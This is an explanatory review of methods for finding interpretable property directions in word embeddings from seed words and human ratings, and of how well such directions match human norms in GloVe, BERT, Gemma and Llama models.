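# Finding property directions in word embeddings from human ratings and seed words

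## Word vectors, human ratings and property directions

A property direction is a line through a language model's word vector space along which words are ordered by some property, such as the size of an animal or the formality of a word. Many papers call these lines interpretable dimensions. Linguists, psychologists and sociologists use them to study what a model has learned from text and to score words that nobody has rated. A researcher can find one by subtracting the vectors of opposed words, such as "large" and "small", or by searching for the line that best matches people's ratings of words. Some recent methods combine the two. Much of the difficulty arises because a model has hundreds of dimensions, while the ratings for a property often cover only about fifty words.

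### From text to word vectors

A word vector, or embedding, is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a word. Each number is a coordinate in one dimension of a space, so a list of two numbers would place the word at a point on a sheet of paper. Real models use hundreds or thousands of numbers per word.

GloVe gives each word a single fixed vector learned from counts of how often words occur near one another. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) illustrates the idea with "ice" and "steam". In a corpus of 6 billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as probable. The ratio was close to 1 for "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither. Training adjusts the vectors until the dot product of two words' vectors (the sum of the products of matching coordinates), plus a constant for each word,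 approximates the logarithm of their co-occurrence count. If the vector for "steam" is subtracted from the vector for "ice", the dot product of the result with a neighbouring word's vector therefore approximates the logarithm of the ratio, up to a constant. That logarithm is about 2.2 for "solid", −2.5 for "gas", and near 0 for "water" and "fashion". The difference between two word vectors thus sorts other words between two poles.

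BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, Facebook's 2019 revision of it, compute a new vector for a word each time it occurs. The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the difference from GloVe with "mouse", which has the same GloVe vector whether it means a rodent or a computer device.

People usually rate words rather than occurrences of words, so comparing embeddings with ratings requires one vector per word. BERT often splits a word into pieces ("kitten" becomes "kit" and "ten" in a Stanford course handout), so researchers average the vectors of the pieces, then average the results over several sentences that contain the word. *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings* (Bommasani, Davis and Cardie, 2020) compared the mean with alternatives such as the coordinate-wise maximum and found that the mean worked best at both steps. Averaging over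 sentences also did much better than feeding the model the word alone. More sentences helped, but *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics* (Vulić, Ponti and colleagues, 2020) found 100 sentences only marginally better than ten.

The remaining average is over layers, the successive stages at which the model recomputes its vectors. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, used ten sentences per word where they could find them and averaged the top four of 24 layers in BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, which have 1,024 dimensions each. But Vulić and colleagues, using 12-layer BERT models and words in isolation, got an average correlation with human similarity judgements of 0.561 from the lower layers and only 0.218 from the top six. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, predicted 58 word properties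 from ten models and found that the final layer was never the best on their main measure. Erk and Apidianaki acknowledge that other layers might have done better. A weak result for BERT may therefore be partly due to the choice of layers, and also to the uneven way contextual vectors fill the space, which Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found in every layer.

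### Human norms and z-scores

Human norms are the average scores people give to words on a property. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) used a typical procedure in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*. They recruited 25 people online for each pairing of a word list with a property. For size, participants rated each word on a slider from 0 ("small, little or tiny") to 100 ("large, big or huge"). The researchers excluded raters whose answers were unusually weakly related to everyone else's, though in most cases there were none, and averaged the remaining scores.

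One rater may spread answers over the whole slider while another stays between 40 and 60. To remove these differences, Grand and colleagues converted each rater's answers to z-scores by subtracting the rater's mean and dividing by the rater's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread. For a rater with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, a score of 80 for "whale" becomes 2. Erk and Apidianaki standardised the averaged ratings again, so that the ratings for each list and property have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and most lie between −2 and 2.

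Averages over 25 people are stable. When Grand and colleagues randomly split the raters in half, the two halves' average ratings had a median correlation of 0.94. Other rating collections use similar numbers of raters and longer word lists. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) used a survey in which about 24 people rated each of 360 words on each scale, and some collections cover tens of thousands of words. An average can still hide disagreement between raters, and raters who see a word on its own have to guess which sense to rate.

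### Scalar projection

Once there is a direction, each word gets a score by scalar projection: drop a perpendicular from the word's point to the line and read off where it lands. For a word vector a and a direction d, the score is

(a · d) / |d|

where a · d is the dot product and |d| is the length of d.

In a model with only two dimensions, suppose "large" is (3, 1) and "small" is (1, 1). The size direction is "large" minus "small", or (2, 0), which has length 2. If "whale" is (5, 2), its dot product with the direction is 5 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 10, and dividing by 2 gives a score of 5. If "mouse" is (1, 4), its score is (1 × 2 + 4 × 0) / 2 = 1. The whale scores higher than "large", which scores 3, and the mouse scores the same as "small". The second coordinate has no effect on these scores, although it differs between the two animals and may well reflect some other property.

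These scores are positions in the model's space. They put the words in order, but their units are unrelated to those of a slider from 0 to 100. To turn them into predicted ratings, a researcher has to fit a conversion (multiply by one constant, add another) on words with known ratings. Some studies use a variant of the score. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) also divides by the length of the word vector, which gives the cosine of the angle between the word vector and the direction. This can change the order when some word vectors are much longer than others.

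### Two routes to a direction

The more common method computes a property's direction from seed words instead of human ratings. A researcher picks these words to mark the two ends of the property. For danger, Grand and colleagues used "dangerous", "deadly" and "threatening" at one end and "safe", "harmless" and "calm" at the other. They subtracted each safe word's vector from each dangerous word's vector and averaged the nine differences to get a seed direction. This equals the mean of the three dangerous vectors minus the mean of the three safe ones. Each pair of words also differs in ways unrelated to danger, and averaging cancels some of those differences.

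The other method starts from the ratings. It takes words with known scores and finds a fitted direction, the one whose projections, after stretching and shifting, come closest to those scores. This method needs no opposed words, which helps when a property has no obvious antonyms, but it does need ratings. The fit is also very flexible, because a direction in GloVe's space has 300 adjustable coordinates.

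The two routes developed in separate fields. Scales between opposites go back to the 1950s, when the psychologist Charles Osgood had people rate words between poles such as soft and hard. Kozlowski and Boutyline trace a line from his scales to word vectors, where early work on analogies had shown that "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues took several such male–female pairs and extracted the main direction their differences shared, to measure gender bias. In 2019 Austin Kozlowski, Matt Taddy and James Evans built directions for affluence, gender, race and morality, and found that sports and kinds of music were ordered along them in line with cultural stereotypes. *Semantic Projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), a preprint of the 2022 study, extended the method from social bias to everyday knowledge about objects. Researchers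 have since applied it to much larger models. Kozlowski and colleagues used the input vectors of Google's Gemma 3 models, and Kozlowski and Boutyline used the middle layers of Meta's Llama 3 models.

The method of fitting directions to labelled examples came instead from work on conceptual spaces. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that concepts occupy regions in a space whose axes are qualities such as size or hue. In 2015 and 2016, Steven Schockaert and collaborators applied this idea to knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between things. Shoaib Jameel and Schockaert trained vectors for the things in such a graph so that their properties would correspond to directions, and this training shaped the whole space. Erk and Apidianaki used the same training goal but didn't change the space, because they wanted to examine the patterns already in GloVe, BERT and RoBERTa.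 They also combined the two approaches by using seed words to guide the fit.

### Testing a direction

A direction fitted to ratings will usually agree with those ratings, whether or not it has captured the property. With enough adjustable coordinates, the fit can match chance patterns in a particular list of words as well as general ones. This is called overfitting, and researchers can detect it only by testing the direction on words they didn't use to fit it. They therefore divide the rated words into training words, which determine the direction, and held-out words, which are used only to test it.

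When few words have ratings, setting some aside for testing leaves even fewer for fitting a direction, and cross-validation makes better use of them. In five-fold cross-validation, a researcher splits the words into five parts, fits a direction on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set once. The researcher reports the average of the five results. With 50 words, each fit uses 40 and each test uses ten. A seed direction needs no training words, but Erk and Apidianaki scored it on the same splits to make the comparison fair.

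Four measures of agreement recur in this work. One is correlation, usually Pearson's, which ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the scores and ratings lie on a rising straight line. A few extreme words can inflate it, and it is too unstable to be very useful with only ten held-out words.

Pairwise order accuracy is the share of word pairs that the direction puts in the same order as human ratings do. If people rate alligators as more dangerous than dolphins, the pair counts as correct when "alligator" projects further towards danger than "dolphin" by any margin. Random scores give an accuracy of about 0.5. The measure is closely related to Kendall's tau, a standard rank correlation. Without ties, tau is twice the accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 0.65 corresponds to a tau of 0.30.

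Ten held-out words form only 45 pairs, so Erk and Apidianaki introduced extended pairwise order accuracy, which also includes every pair of one held-out word and one training word. With 40 training words, this adds 400 pairs. The measure excludes pairs of two training words.

The extra pairs can raise a fitted direction's score even when it carries no information about the held-out words. Suppose the direction places the training words exactly where their ratings put them, and every held-out word in the middle of the scale. A held-out word is then in the wrong order only with the training words between the middle and its true position, which is a quarter of them when averaged over all true positions. About 75% of the mixed pairs are therefore in the right order. The usual benchmark of 0.5 is too low for a fitted direction whose predictions stay near the middle, but it holds for seed directions,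 which have not seen the training ratings.

Published figures look consistent with this. *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity* (Neu, Dillon and Erk, 2025) reports both measures on the object ratings of Grand and colleagues. Seed directions scored 0.629 on the plain measure and 0.631 on the extended one. A method that combines ratings with seeds scored 0.701 and 0.779, and a newer method that fits the order of the ratings without any seeds scored 0.703 and 0.797. Both fitted methods beat seed directions on both measures, but their lead on the plain measure is less than half their lead on the extended one.

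Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings, so a direction has to produce numbers on the scale of the ratings as well as put the words in the right order. For seed directions, Erk and Apidianaki fitted the conversion to that scale on the training words. Predicting the mean for every word gives an error of about 1 on z-scored ratings, because the average squared distance from the mean is the variance, and standardising sets the variance to 1. An error well above 1 is therefore worse than ignoring the word vectors. Studies with more ratings often report the same information as R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the error to the variance. R² is 0 for predicting the mean, 1 for perfect prediction, and below 0 for anything worse than the mean.

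### Evidence about the model, or scores for new words

Researchers want property directions for two purposes, and a result that is good enough for one may not be for the other.

Researchers who want evidence of what a model has learned from text have to show that the order of the words comes from the vectors and that it reflects the property in question. Grand and colleagues stress that seed directions have an advantage here, because human ratings are used only in the test, so agreement with them cannot be a product of the fit. A method trained on ratings can use any weighted mixture of coordinates that predicts them. Tikhomirova and Wulff warn that such a method may exploit some correlated property of the words, so good prediction alone does not establish what the vectors encode. As a control, they fit the same method to shuffled ratings and subtract the result. Neither using seed words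 nor subtracting this control rules out a correlated property entirely. For example, a seed direction for formality may partly follow how rare words are. The comparison should therefore include a frequency baseline, which ranks words only by how often they occur in a large corpus.

Others want usable scores for words without ratings. Neu and colleagues, for example, used a fitted direction to simulate the animacy scores they needed for a set of verbs. For this purpose, accuracy on held-out words matters more than why the direction works, and that includes mean squared error if later calculations will use the scores as numbers. The held-out words also have to resemble the words that need scores, because cross-validation on fifty animals doesn't test whether a direction works for verbs.

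## Seed-word directions tested against human ratings

A seed direction is built without human ratings, so all the ratings can be used to test it. Gabriel Grand, Idan Blank, Francisco Pereira and Evelina Fedorenko tested seed directions this way on everyday objects. They posted a preprint in 2018 and published a revised version in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2022. Erk and Apidianaki, and later Neu and colleagues, reused the ratings from this study.

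### The object study

Grand and colleagues used nine lists of words. Three contained proper names (first names, US states and cities around the world), and the others covered sports, professions, clothing, animals, mythological creatures and weather phenomena. Six lists had 50 words each, and the others had 49 professions, 37 weather phenomena and 34 animals. Most lists consisted of the most frequent nouns in their category. To vary gender, the researchers chose 20 common male names, 20 common female names and ten unisex ones, and balanced the professions between stereotypically male and female jobs.

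The 17 properties were age, arousal, cost, danger, gender, intelligence, location (indoors or outdoors), loudness, political leaning, religiosity, size, speed, temperature, valence (good or bad), wealth, weight and wetness. Many of the 153 pairings of a list with a property make little sense, such as first names with temperature. The researchers picked 45 pairings by intuition. They also surveyed 50 people, asking how likely they would be to describe, say, animals as large or small, and selected 37 pairings from the answers. The two selections shared 26 pairings, so together they gave 56 different pairings to be rated.

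The study needed 1,400 raters, 25 for each pairing. Each end of a rater's slider was labeled with three words. The same six words defined the seed direction, so the question and the direction were based on the same description of the property.

The researchers excluded four of the 56 pairings from the main analysis because raters barely agreed on them. These were cities by temperature, cities by wealth, clothing by arousal and clothing by size. For every pairing, the researchers correlated each rater's scores with the average of the other raters' scores. The typical correlation in these four was below 0.07, far lower than in the other 52. When raters agree so little, their average is mostly noise, so it isn't a meaningful test of a direction. Clothing by size may have confused people because most garments come in every size.

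Grand and colleagues built the seed directions for the remaining 52 pairings from 300-dimensional GloVe vectors trained on about 42 billion words of web text.

### How well the directions matched

The median correlation between projections and ratings was 0.47, and 25 of the 52 pairings exceeded 0.5. Median pairwise order accuracy was 65%. To see how often chance could produce such matches, the researchers shuffled the projected scores among the words 10,000 times for each pairing. After a correction for the number of tests, the real result was significantly better than the shuffled ones on both measures in 32 pairings.

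Noise in the ratings explains very little of the shortfall. Grand and colleagues corrected for it differently in the two versions of their study. In the preprint, they divided each correlation by the typical agreement between one rater and the rest, which had a median of 0.76, and the median correlation rose to 0.61. In the journal version, they divided by the much higher agreement between two random halves of the raters and got 0.52. The second method is fairer because the test compares directions with average ratings, not one person's ratings, but it still overcorrects. The textbook correction divides by the square root of the reliability of the full average, which would raise the median correlation from 0.47 to only about 0.48.

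The journal version divides the directions' 65% order accuracy by the 88% agreement between halves of the raters and reports an adjusted figure of 74% (the preprint had 90%). This adjustment also needs care, because the same division would turn pure guessing, which scores 50%, into 57%. More simply, the directions got about two fifths of the way from chance to the agreement between two groups of people.

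Results also varied widely around the median. Names by gender had a correlation of 0.94 and an order accuracy of 87%, while cities by cost had −0.15 and 47%. This table gives the correlations for six of the properties.

| Property | Correlation with ratings, by word list |
|---|---|
| Gender | names 0.94, professions 0.92, sports 0.85, mythological creatures 0.82, clothing 0.81, animals 0.70 |
| Danger | weather 0.79, mythological creatures 0.72, cities 0.71, animals 0.60, professions 0.45, sports 0.38 |
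| Intelligence | names 0.65, sports 0.61, professions 0.47, cities 0.18, states 0.11, animals 0.08 |
| Wealth | names 0.53, professions 0.53, states 0.52, sports 0.43, clothing 0.37 |
| Size | mythological creatures 0.70, animals 0.67, states 0.35, cities 0.14 |
| Cost | states 0.02, clothing −0.09, cities −0.15 |

The gender and danger directions correlated significantly with human ratings for every list, and the cost direction did for none. The size direction worked for creatures but not for places. Some of the successes concern stereotypes. For example, a first name has no intelligence, so the raters and GloVe's training text can only reflect what people associate with the name.

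For animals, the seed-word direction for weight had a correlation of 0.07 with human ratings, while the direction for size had 0.67. Big animals are generally heavy, so a direction that orders animals by size should also order them fairly well by weight. The animals' vectors must therefore contain much of the information needed to order them by weight, but the direction built from the weight seed words didn't capture it. This means a low score for a seed-word direction is weak evidence that the property is missing from the embedding.

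Disagreement among raters doesn't explain much of this variation. Across the 52 pairings, order accuracy correlated at only 0.17 with the agreement between halves of the raters, which was not significant. The correlation measure was more closely related to that agreement, at 0.39.

Grand and colleagues repeated the study with four other models. The median correlation was 0.41 for FastText and 0.33 for word2vec, both of which give each word a fixed vector, as GloVe does. It was 0.26 for ELMo and 0.42 for BERT, which compute a word's vector from its context. BERT's median order accuracy was 65%, the same as GloVe's.

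### Do a few extreme words carry the result?

A high correlation might depend on a few obvious cases. Text often mentions that whales are big and mice are small, so a direction could place these two correctly and order every other animal randomly.

To check this, Grand and colleagues took the 32 pairings with significant results and repeatedly removed the words with the highest and lowest average ratings until ten words were gone, a fifth of a 50-word list. The median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47, and median order accuracy from 73% to 66%. Agreement between halves of the raters also fell, from 0.95 to 0.90, because people are less sure about middling cases. The decline in the directions' performance did not differ significantly from the decline in the raters' agreement.

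Some decline was inevitable, because removing the extremes narrows the range of the ratings, and the same amount of error then has a larger effect on the correlation. More importantly, the remaining words were still in the right order 66% of the time, so the directions do carry information about ordinary cases, though much less than the starting correlation of 0.61 suggests. The 32 pairings were also the more successful ones to begin with.

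### Why some properties work better than others

The spread of the ratings matters a great deal. Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?*, tested seed directions on 57 words for kinds of people, such as "judge", "thug" and "toddler". They collected ratings from 247 people on 17 properties: goodness, strength, activity, age, gender, five racial or ethnic categories, and associations with seven institutions such as medicine and the family. They added three existing sets of ratings and tried many combinations of embedding, seed words and scoring formula.

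The average correlation over all combinations was 0.32. The choice of property affected accuracy more than the method of measuring it. Gender and associations with medicine or the family were measured well, while age and most racial categories were measured badly. Accuracy tended to be higher for properties on which the 57 words differed more in the survey. The correlation between the variance of a property's average ratings and its estimated effect on accuracy was 0.91. If people rate most of the words about the same, small errors in the projections are enough to change their order.

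The choice of words can therefore decide whether an embedding seems to contain a property. Joseph and Morgan note that a list of strongly racialised words with no gender associations might reverse their results for race and gender. In the object study, the two highest correlations were for names by gender and professions by gender, and the researchers had designed both lists to vary in gender. This design can't fully explain the high correlations, because sports by gender reached 0.85 with a list that wasn't designed that way.

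Joseph and Morgan also calculated how often an embedding ranked each word correctly relative to words whose ratings clearly differed from its own. Accuracy was 74.9% on average and almost 100% for words at the extremes of a property. These figures are for the combination of embedding, seeds and formula that correlated best with the ratings of each property, so a researcher without ratings to guide that choice should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

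Grand and colleagues suggest other causes. Speakers may describe some kinds of experience less consistently than others, or seldom write about them, which would leave an embedding little to learn from. The seed words may also suit one category better than another. *Context Matters* (Iordan, Giallanza and colleagues, 2019) replaced the adjectives with objects from each category, so the size direction for natural things had different end points from the one for means of transport. This ties the direction more closely to the category, but the researcher has to know in advance which objects belong at the ends, which in effect means supplying a few ratings.

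### Gemma, Llama and Qwen

Each list in the object study contains a single kind of thing. Two more recent studies tested seed directions on a mixed list of 360 words, including "army", "puppies", "chair" and "fraud". Psychologists first used this list in a rating study in 1958. The new ratings came from 1,750 people who roughly represent the US population. Both studies needed access to the models' internal vectors, so they used models whose weights anyone can download.

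In the 2025 study, Kozlowski and colleagues took word vectors from the embedding matrices of three Gemma 3 models, with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. An embedding matrix holds one fixed vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). These vectors are the input to the model's first layer, so like GloVe's they don't depend on context. The researchers dropped 59 words that the models split into several tokens, which left 301. They also reduced the survey's 40 scales to 28, because some were near-duplicates, some had ratings that varied too much, and some had too few antonyms.

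Each scale had ten antonym pairs, such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "awful". The researchers scaled each pair's difference to a length of 1, so that no pair would dominate, and averaged the ten differences. Correlations between the scores and human ratings ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across scales. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

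The 2026 study used activations, the vectors a model computes in its layers as it processes a text. Kozlowski and Boutyline put each of the 360 words into four short prompts, such as a request to define the word. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt and then over the four prompts. They did the same for the antonyms, again with ten pairs for each of 32 scales. They used layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B, about 30% of the way through the model, and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B, halfway through. They chose these layers after preliminary tests of where the structure emerged clearly. If those tests used the same ratings, this choice may have slightly inflated the results.

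Correlations with the ratings ranged from just above 0.3 for the weakest scales to above 0.8 for the strongest. The 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 70-billion-parameter one. Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results.

These figures don't show progress since GloVe's median of 0.47, because the tests differ. A mixed list that runs from "thief" to "peace" varies more in goodness than a list of fifty cities, and Joseph and Morgan's results suggest that this alone would raise the correlations. The newer studies also use different scales, and ten pairs of seed words instead of three words at each end. They do show that the method still works on large language models, in both their input vectors and their middle layers.

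### Many scales, about three underlying ones

Ratings on different scales are substantially correlated. People tend to rate soft things as kind and strong things as big. Osgood and later psychologists found that ratings on dozens of scales reduce to three underlying ones with fairly little loss: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

Kozlowski and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Gemma using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted combination of scales on which the words differ most, then repeats the search for combinations uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If the 28 scales were unrelated, the first three components would account for about 11% (3/28) of the variance in the projections. In the three Gemma models, they accounted for between 40% and 55%.

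The first component was clearly evaluation in both Gemma and the survey. The others matched less closely. Gemma's second component was closer to vibrancy than to strength, with "plain" and "slow" at one end and "spicy" and "fiery" at the other, and its third roughly corresponded to activity. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that in the Llama models, too, only the first component closely matched its counterpart in the survey. However, when the researchers allowed the first three components to rotate, they spanned a space similar to the survey's.

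Correlated projections might merely reflect which words are on the list. A stricter test compares the directions themselves, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposites. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, many pairs of directions had cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. Across all pairs of scales, the cosine in the model had a correlation of 0.76 with the correlation in the survey. When Kozlowski and Boutyline applied principal component analysis to the directions instead of the projections, the first three components accounted for more than 45% of the variance in the smaller Llama model and more than 33% in the larger one, compared with about 9% expected for unrelated directions.

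Grand and colleagues had described their directions in GloVe as effectively at right angles, because the average cosine between difference vectors from separate properties was only 0.095. That low average is compatible with the later findings, since most pairs of properties can be nearly unrelated while a few, such as danger and valence, align enough to matter.

### Moving a word along one direction

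If two directions are not at right angles, moving a word along one also moves it along the other. Let f and g be directions of length 1, and add c times f to a word vector w. The word's new score on g is

(w + c f) · g = w · g + c (f · g)

and f · g is the cosine between the two directions. Suppose the cosine between the beauty and kindness directions is 0.3, and a researcher moves "winter" towards beauty by 0.35 of the length of its vector. Its score on kindness then rises by 0.3 × 0.35, or about a tenth of that length.

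The arithmetic guarantees this shift in the projection, but not a matching change in the model's output, so the two studies tested for one. Kozlowski and colleagues asked Gemma whether it associated a given word more with, for example, "kind" or "cruel", and recorded the probability of each answer. They then moved the word's input vector along a different direction by 0.35 of its length, restored the original length, and asked again. The answers shifted on scales they had not targeted, and the shift grew with the cosine between the scale's direction and the direction of the move. In the smallest model, the shift averaged 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs of directions. The larger models also showed a clear relationship.

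Kozlowski and Boutyline found the same relationship when they altered activations in the middle layers. They changed only the vectors at the word's own positions, so the intervention could not directly force the next word. The side effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model than in the smaller one, but the intended effects were also about ten times weaker. They therefore attribute the difference to the larger model being harder to alter in this way, rather than to its directions being more independent.

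### Matching ratings by way of another property

These overlaps make it harder to interpret a match between a direction and ratings. Suppose a direction built from "beautiful" and "ugly" measures only whether a word is good or bad, and its scores correlate at 0.6 with ratings of goodness. Suppose also that people's ratings of beauty and goodness correlate at 0.8. If the direction has no other connection with beauty, its correlation with the beauty ratings will be 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, about the median in the object study.

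In the object study, the danger direction could be partly measuring pleasantness. Its seed words include "deadly" and "threatening" at one end and "safe" and "calm" at the other, which also differ in how pleasant they are. For mythological creatures, the danger direction reached 0.72 and the valence direction 0.64, but monsters are both dangerous and bad, so these may not be two separate successes. Still, the directions can't all be measuring the same thing. The danger direction separates dolphins from alligators, which the size direction puts close together, and the size and weight directions gave very different results for animals.

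A stronger test would check whether a direction matches ratings of its own property better than ratings of related properties, or whether it still predicts ratings of its own property among words that people rate as equally good. Word lists in which ratings of the two properties diverge are especially useful here. Neither a high correlation nor the shuffling test used by Grand and colleagues can show that a direction captures its own property rather than a related one, because shuffling destroys the connection with every property at once.

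Whitening roughly removes the overlap from the model's space by rescaling it so that the vectors vary equally in all directions and no two directions of variation are correlated. Kozlowski and colleagues tried it on Gemma, and the average correlation with human ratings dropped by about 20%. They conclude that the overlaps accurately reflect how people connect these properties, since people's own judgements draw on the same connections. But the correlation would also drop if part of the original agreement came from the shared good–bad component. A researcher should keep that component when predicting ratings, because it helps, but it is a confound when claiming that a model represents beauty as distinct from goodness.

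## How the choice of seed words changes the result

Two researchers measuring the same property in the same embedding can get different answers because they chose different seed words. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviewers portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. They took six lists of words for women from earlier studies. One list included "sister" and "daughter", while another included "nanny" and "socialite". They compared each list with a vector for unpleasantness, using embeddings trained on two sets of reviews. The lists gave similar results for the romance reviews but widely varying results for the history and biography reviews, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on the list.

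### Agreement among seed pairs

In their preprint, Grand and colleagues measured the cosine between each of a property's nine seed-word differences, such as "large" minus "small", and the average of the other eight. The mean was 0.533, an angle of just under 60 degrees, compared with 0.095 between different properties.

Some of that gap arises because the nine differences share words. "Large" appears in three of them, and each difference shares a word with four of the other eight. Suppose all six seed vectors had a length of 1 and were at right angles to one another, so that "large" was no closer to "huge" than to "small". The sum of the other eight differences would contain "large" and "small" twice each and the remaining four words three times each. Its dot product with "large" minus "small" would be 4, and the two lengths would be √44 and √2. The shared words alone would therefore produce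 a cosine of 4/√88, or about 0.43. An agreement of 0.533 is modest compared with 0.43. Comparing only differences that share no words would give a fairer figure.

### Removing one end

A simpler method leaves out the opposite words and scores animals for size by their projection onto the average of "large", "big" and "huge". Grand and colleagues tried this for all 52 pairings, and the median correlation with human ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.18. When they used only the low end ("small", "little" and "tiny" for size), it fell to 0. Median pairwise order accuracy was 58% for the high end and 50%, which is chance, for the low end. Measuring each word's distance from one end gave even worse results.

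Subtraction helps because antonyms occur in similar contexts, so their vectors have a lot in common. "Large" and "small" are both everyday adjectives for physical things, and a noun may project strongly onto either one for that reason alone. In the earlier two-dimensional example, "small" was (1, 1), "whale" was (5, 2) and "mouse" was (1, 4). The dot product with "small" is 7 for the whale and 5 for the mouse, so using "small" alone would rank the whale as smaller than the mouse.

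Let c be the average of the vectors for "large" and "small", and let s be half of "large" − "small". Then "large" is c + s and "small" is c − s. The dot product of a word vector w with "large" is w · c + w · s, and the first term can be much larger than the second. Subtracting "small" from "large" removes the shared part c and leaves 2s. Any other difference between the two ends also remains, such as the difference in pleasantness between the danger seeds.

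### Coherence

Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 seed sets from 18 widely cited studies of bias and proposed a test that needs no human ratings. The test first builds a direction, for example by subtracting the mean vector of one seed set from the mean vector of the other. It then ranks every word in the vocabulary by its cosine with that direction and finds the average rank of each seed set. Coherence is the absolute difference between the two averages, scaled from 0 to 1. If the sets have average ranks of 500 and 9,500 in a vocabulary of 10,000 words, coherence is high.

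The table gives a few words from each set. The first four pairs of sets come from published studies. Antoniak and Mimno generated the other two by picking words at random and adding each word's four nearest neighbours.

| One end | Other end | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| executive, management, professional | home, parents, children | 0.93 |
| sister, mother, aunt | brother, father, uncle | 0.91 |
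| countrywoman, sororal, witches | countryman, fraternal, wizards | 0.38 |
| Black surnames: harris, robinson, howard | White surnames: harris, nelson, robinson | 0.05 |
| mile, yards, feet | example, instance, explanation | 1.00 |
| sticks, onions, mozzarella | potatoes, onions, lemon | 0.55 |

The low score for the surnames reflects a fault in the sets, since some names are on both lists. But the highest-scoring pair of sets doesn't mark a property, because nothing increases steadily from "example" to "mile". Coherence measures how well a direction separates the words that defined it, so any two distinct clusters of words will score high.

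The coherence measure may also give good seeds low scores. After rebuilding the method and retraining the embeddings, van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, found that coherence fell in all four collections of text as the two seed sets became more similar. Antonyms often have similar vectors, so two seed sets that differ mainly in temperature could score lower than two that also differ in topic.

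Some methods are also sensitive to how the seeds are paired. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the partners in Bolukbasi's male–female pairs, the single dominant direction disappeared. For pairs about social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", shuffling instead made the main direction account for more of the variance. Grand and colleagues avoid this problem because the difference between two means is the same however the words are paired.

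### Leaving out one seed at a time

A stricter check is to test a direction on a seed word that was not used to define it. Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022) used this kind of check on 723 directions in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*. They took the seed adjectives from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and links opposites, with about ten for each end of a direction.

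They remove each adjective in turn, build the direction from the rest, and compute the cosine between the direction and the removed adjective. The cosine should be positive for adjectives from one end and negative for those from the other. They reverse the sign for the second end, average the cosines for each end, and call the direction consistent if neither average is below zero. This standard is lenient, because each end would pass about half the time even if the same adjectives were assigned to the two ends at random.

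Only 503 of the 723 directions passed the check in GloVe. The worst failures often involved spatial terms, such as east and west or left and right. When Lucy and colleagues used BERT and averaged each adjective over random sentences, only 393 passed. They then selected sentences by hiding the adjective and having BERT predict the missing word. They discarded sentences where antonyms were more probable than synonyms, and kept the 100 remaining sentences where synonyms were most probable. With this selection, and after standardising each coordinate of the vectors, 512 directions passed. The result therefore depends on how a researcher computes the word vectors as well as on the seeds.

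There is some evidence that more consistent methods work better in practice. Three students ranked five ways of building the directions by how well the resulting adjectives suited eleven groups of occupations, such as sports and engineering. The most consistent method had the best average rank, 1.97, and the least consistent had the worst, 3.58.

But a direction can pass this check without measuring the intended property. Two unrelated sets, such as words for lengths and words for examples, would probably pass, because "feet" is closer to "mile" than to "instance" even when it is left out. If the formal seeds are all rarer than the informal ones, the direction will partly measure rarity, which will help each left-out seed pass. Antoniak and Mimno cite earlier work in which some seeds meant to capture gender produced a direction for age instead.

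A direction for the right property can still give misleading results. Lucy and colleagues found that health occupations were strongly associated with the "unhealthy" and "asthmatic" end of a direction. They attribute this to doctors working where illness is common, rather than being ill themselves.

### Replacing weak seeds

Sociologists have turned similar checks into tools for improving a seed list. Andrei Boutyline and Ethan Johnston's PairDir (2023) scores each pair by how nearly parallel its difference vector is to those of the other pairs. *Juxtaposing “Anchor” Terms*, a guide to the text-analysis package text2map, applies it to eight pairs for softness. "Soft" and "hard" score 0.297, while "delicate" and "dense" score −0.004. To replace "delicate", Boutyline and Johnston tried each of roughly 100,000 words in its place, then looked through the 100 highest-scoring words for one with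 a suitable meaning.

That last step is essential. The guide also pairs "dense" with 100 random words. The best of them, "vomitous", scores 0.057, higher than "delicate" did, though it has nothing to do with softness.

Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues present a newer measure in *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (2026). They simulate documents that contain fewer and fewer seed words, then measure how strongly the documents' similarity to the direction depends on the share of seeds. They checked the measure against dictionaries and expert-annotated social media posts, which is a better safeguard than consistency among the seeds alone.

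### Choosing seeds by how well they predict grammar

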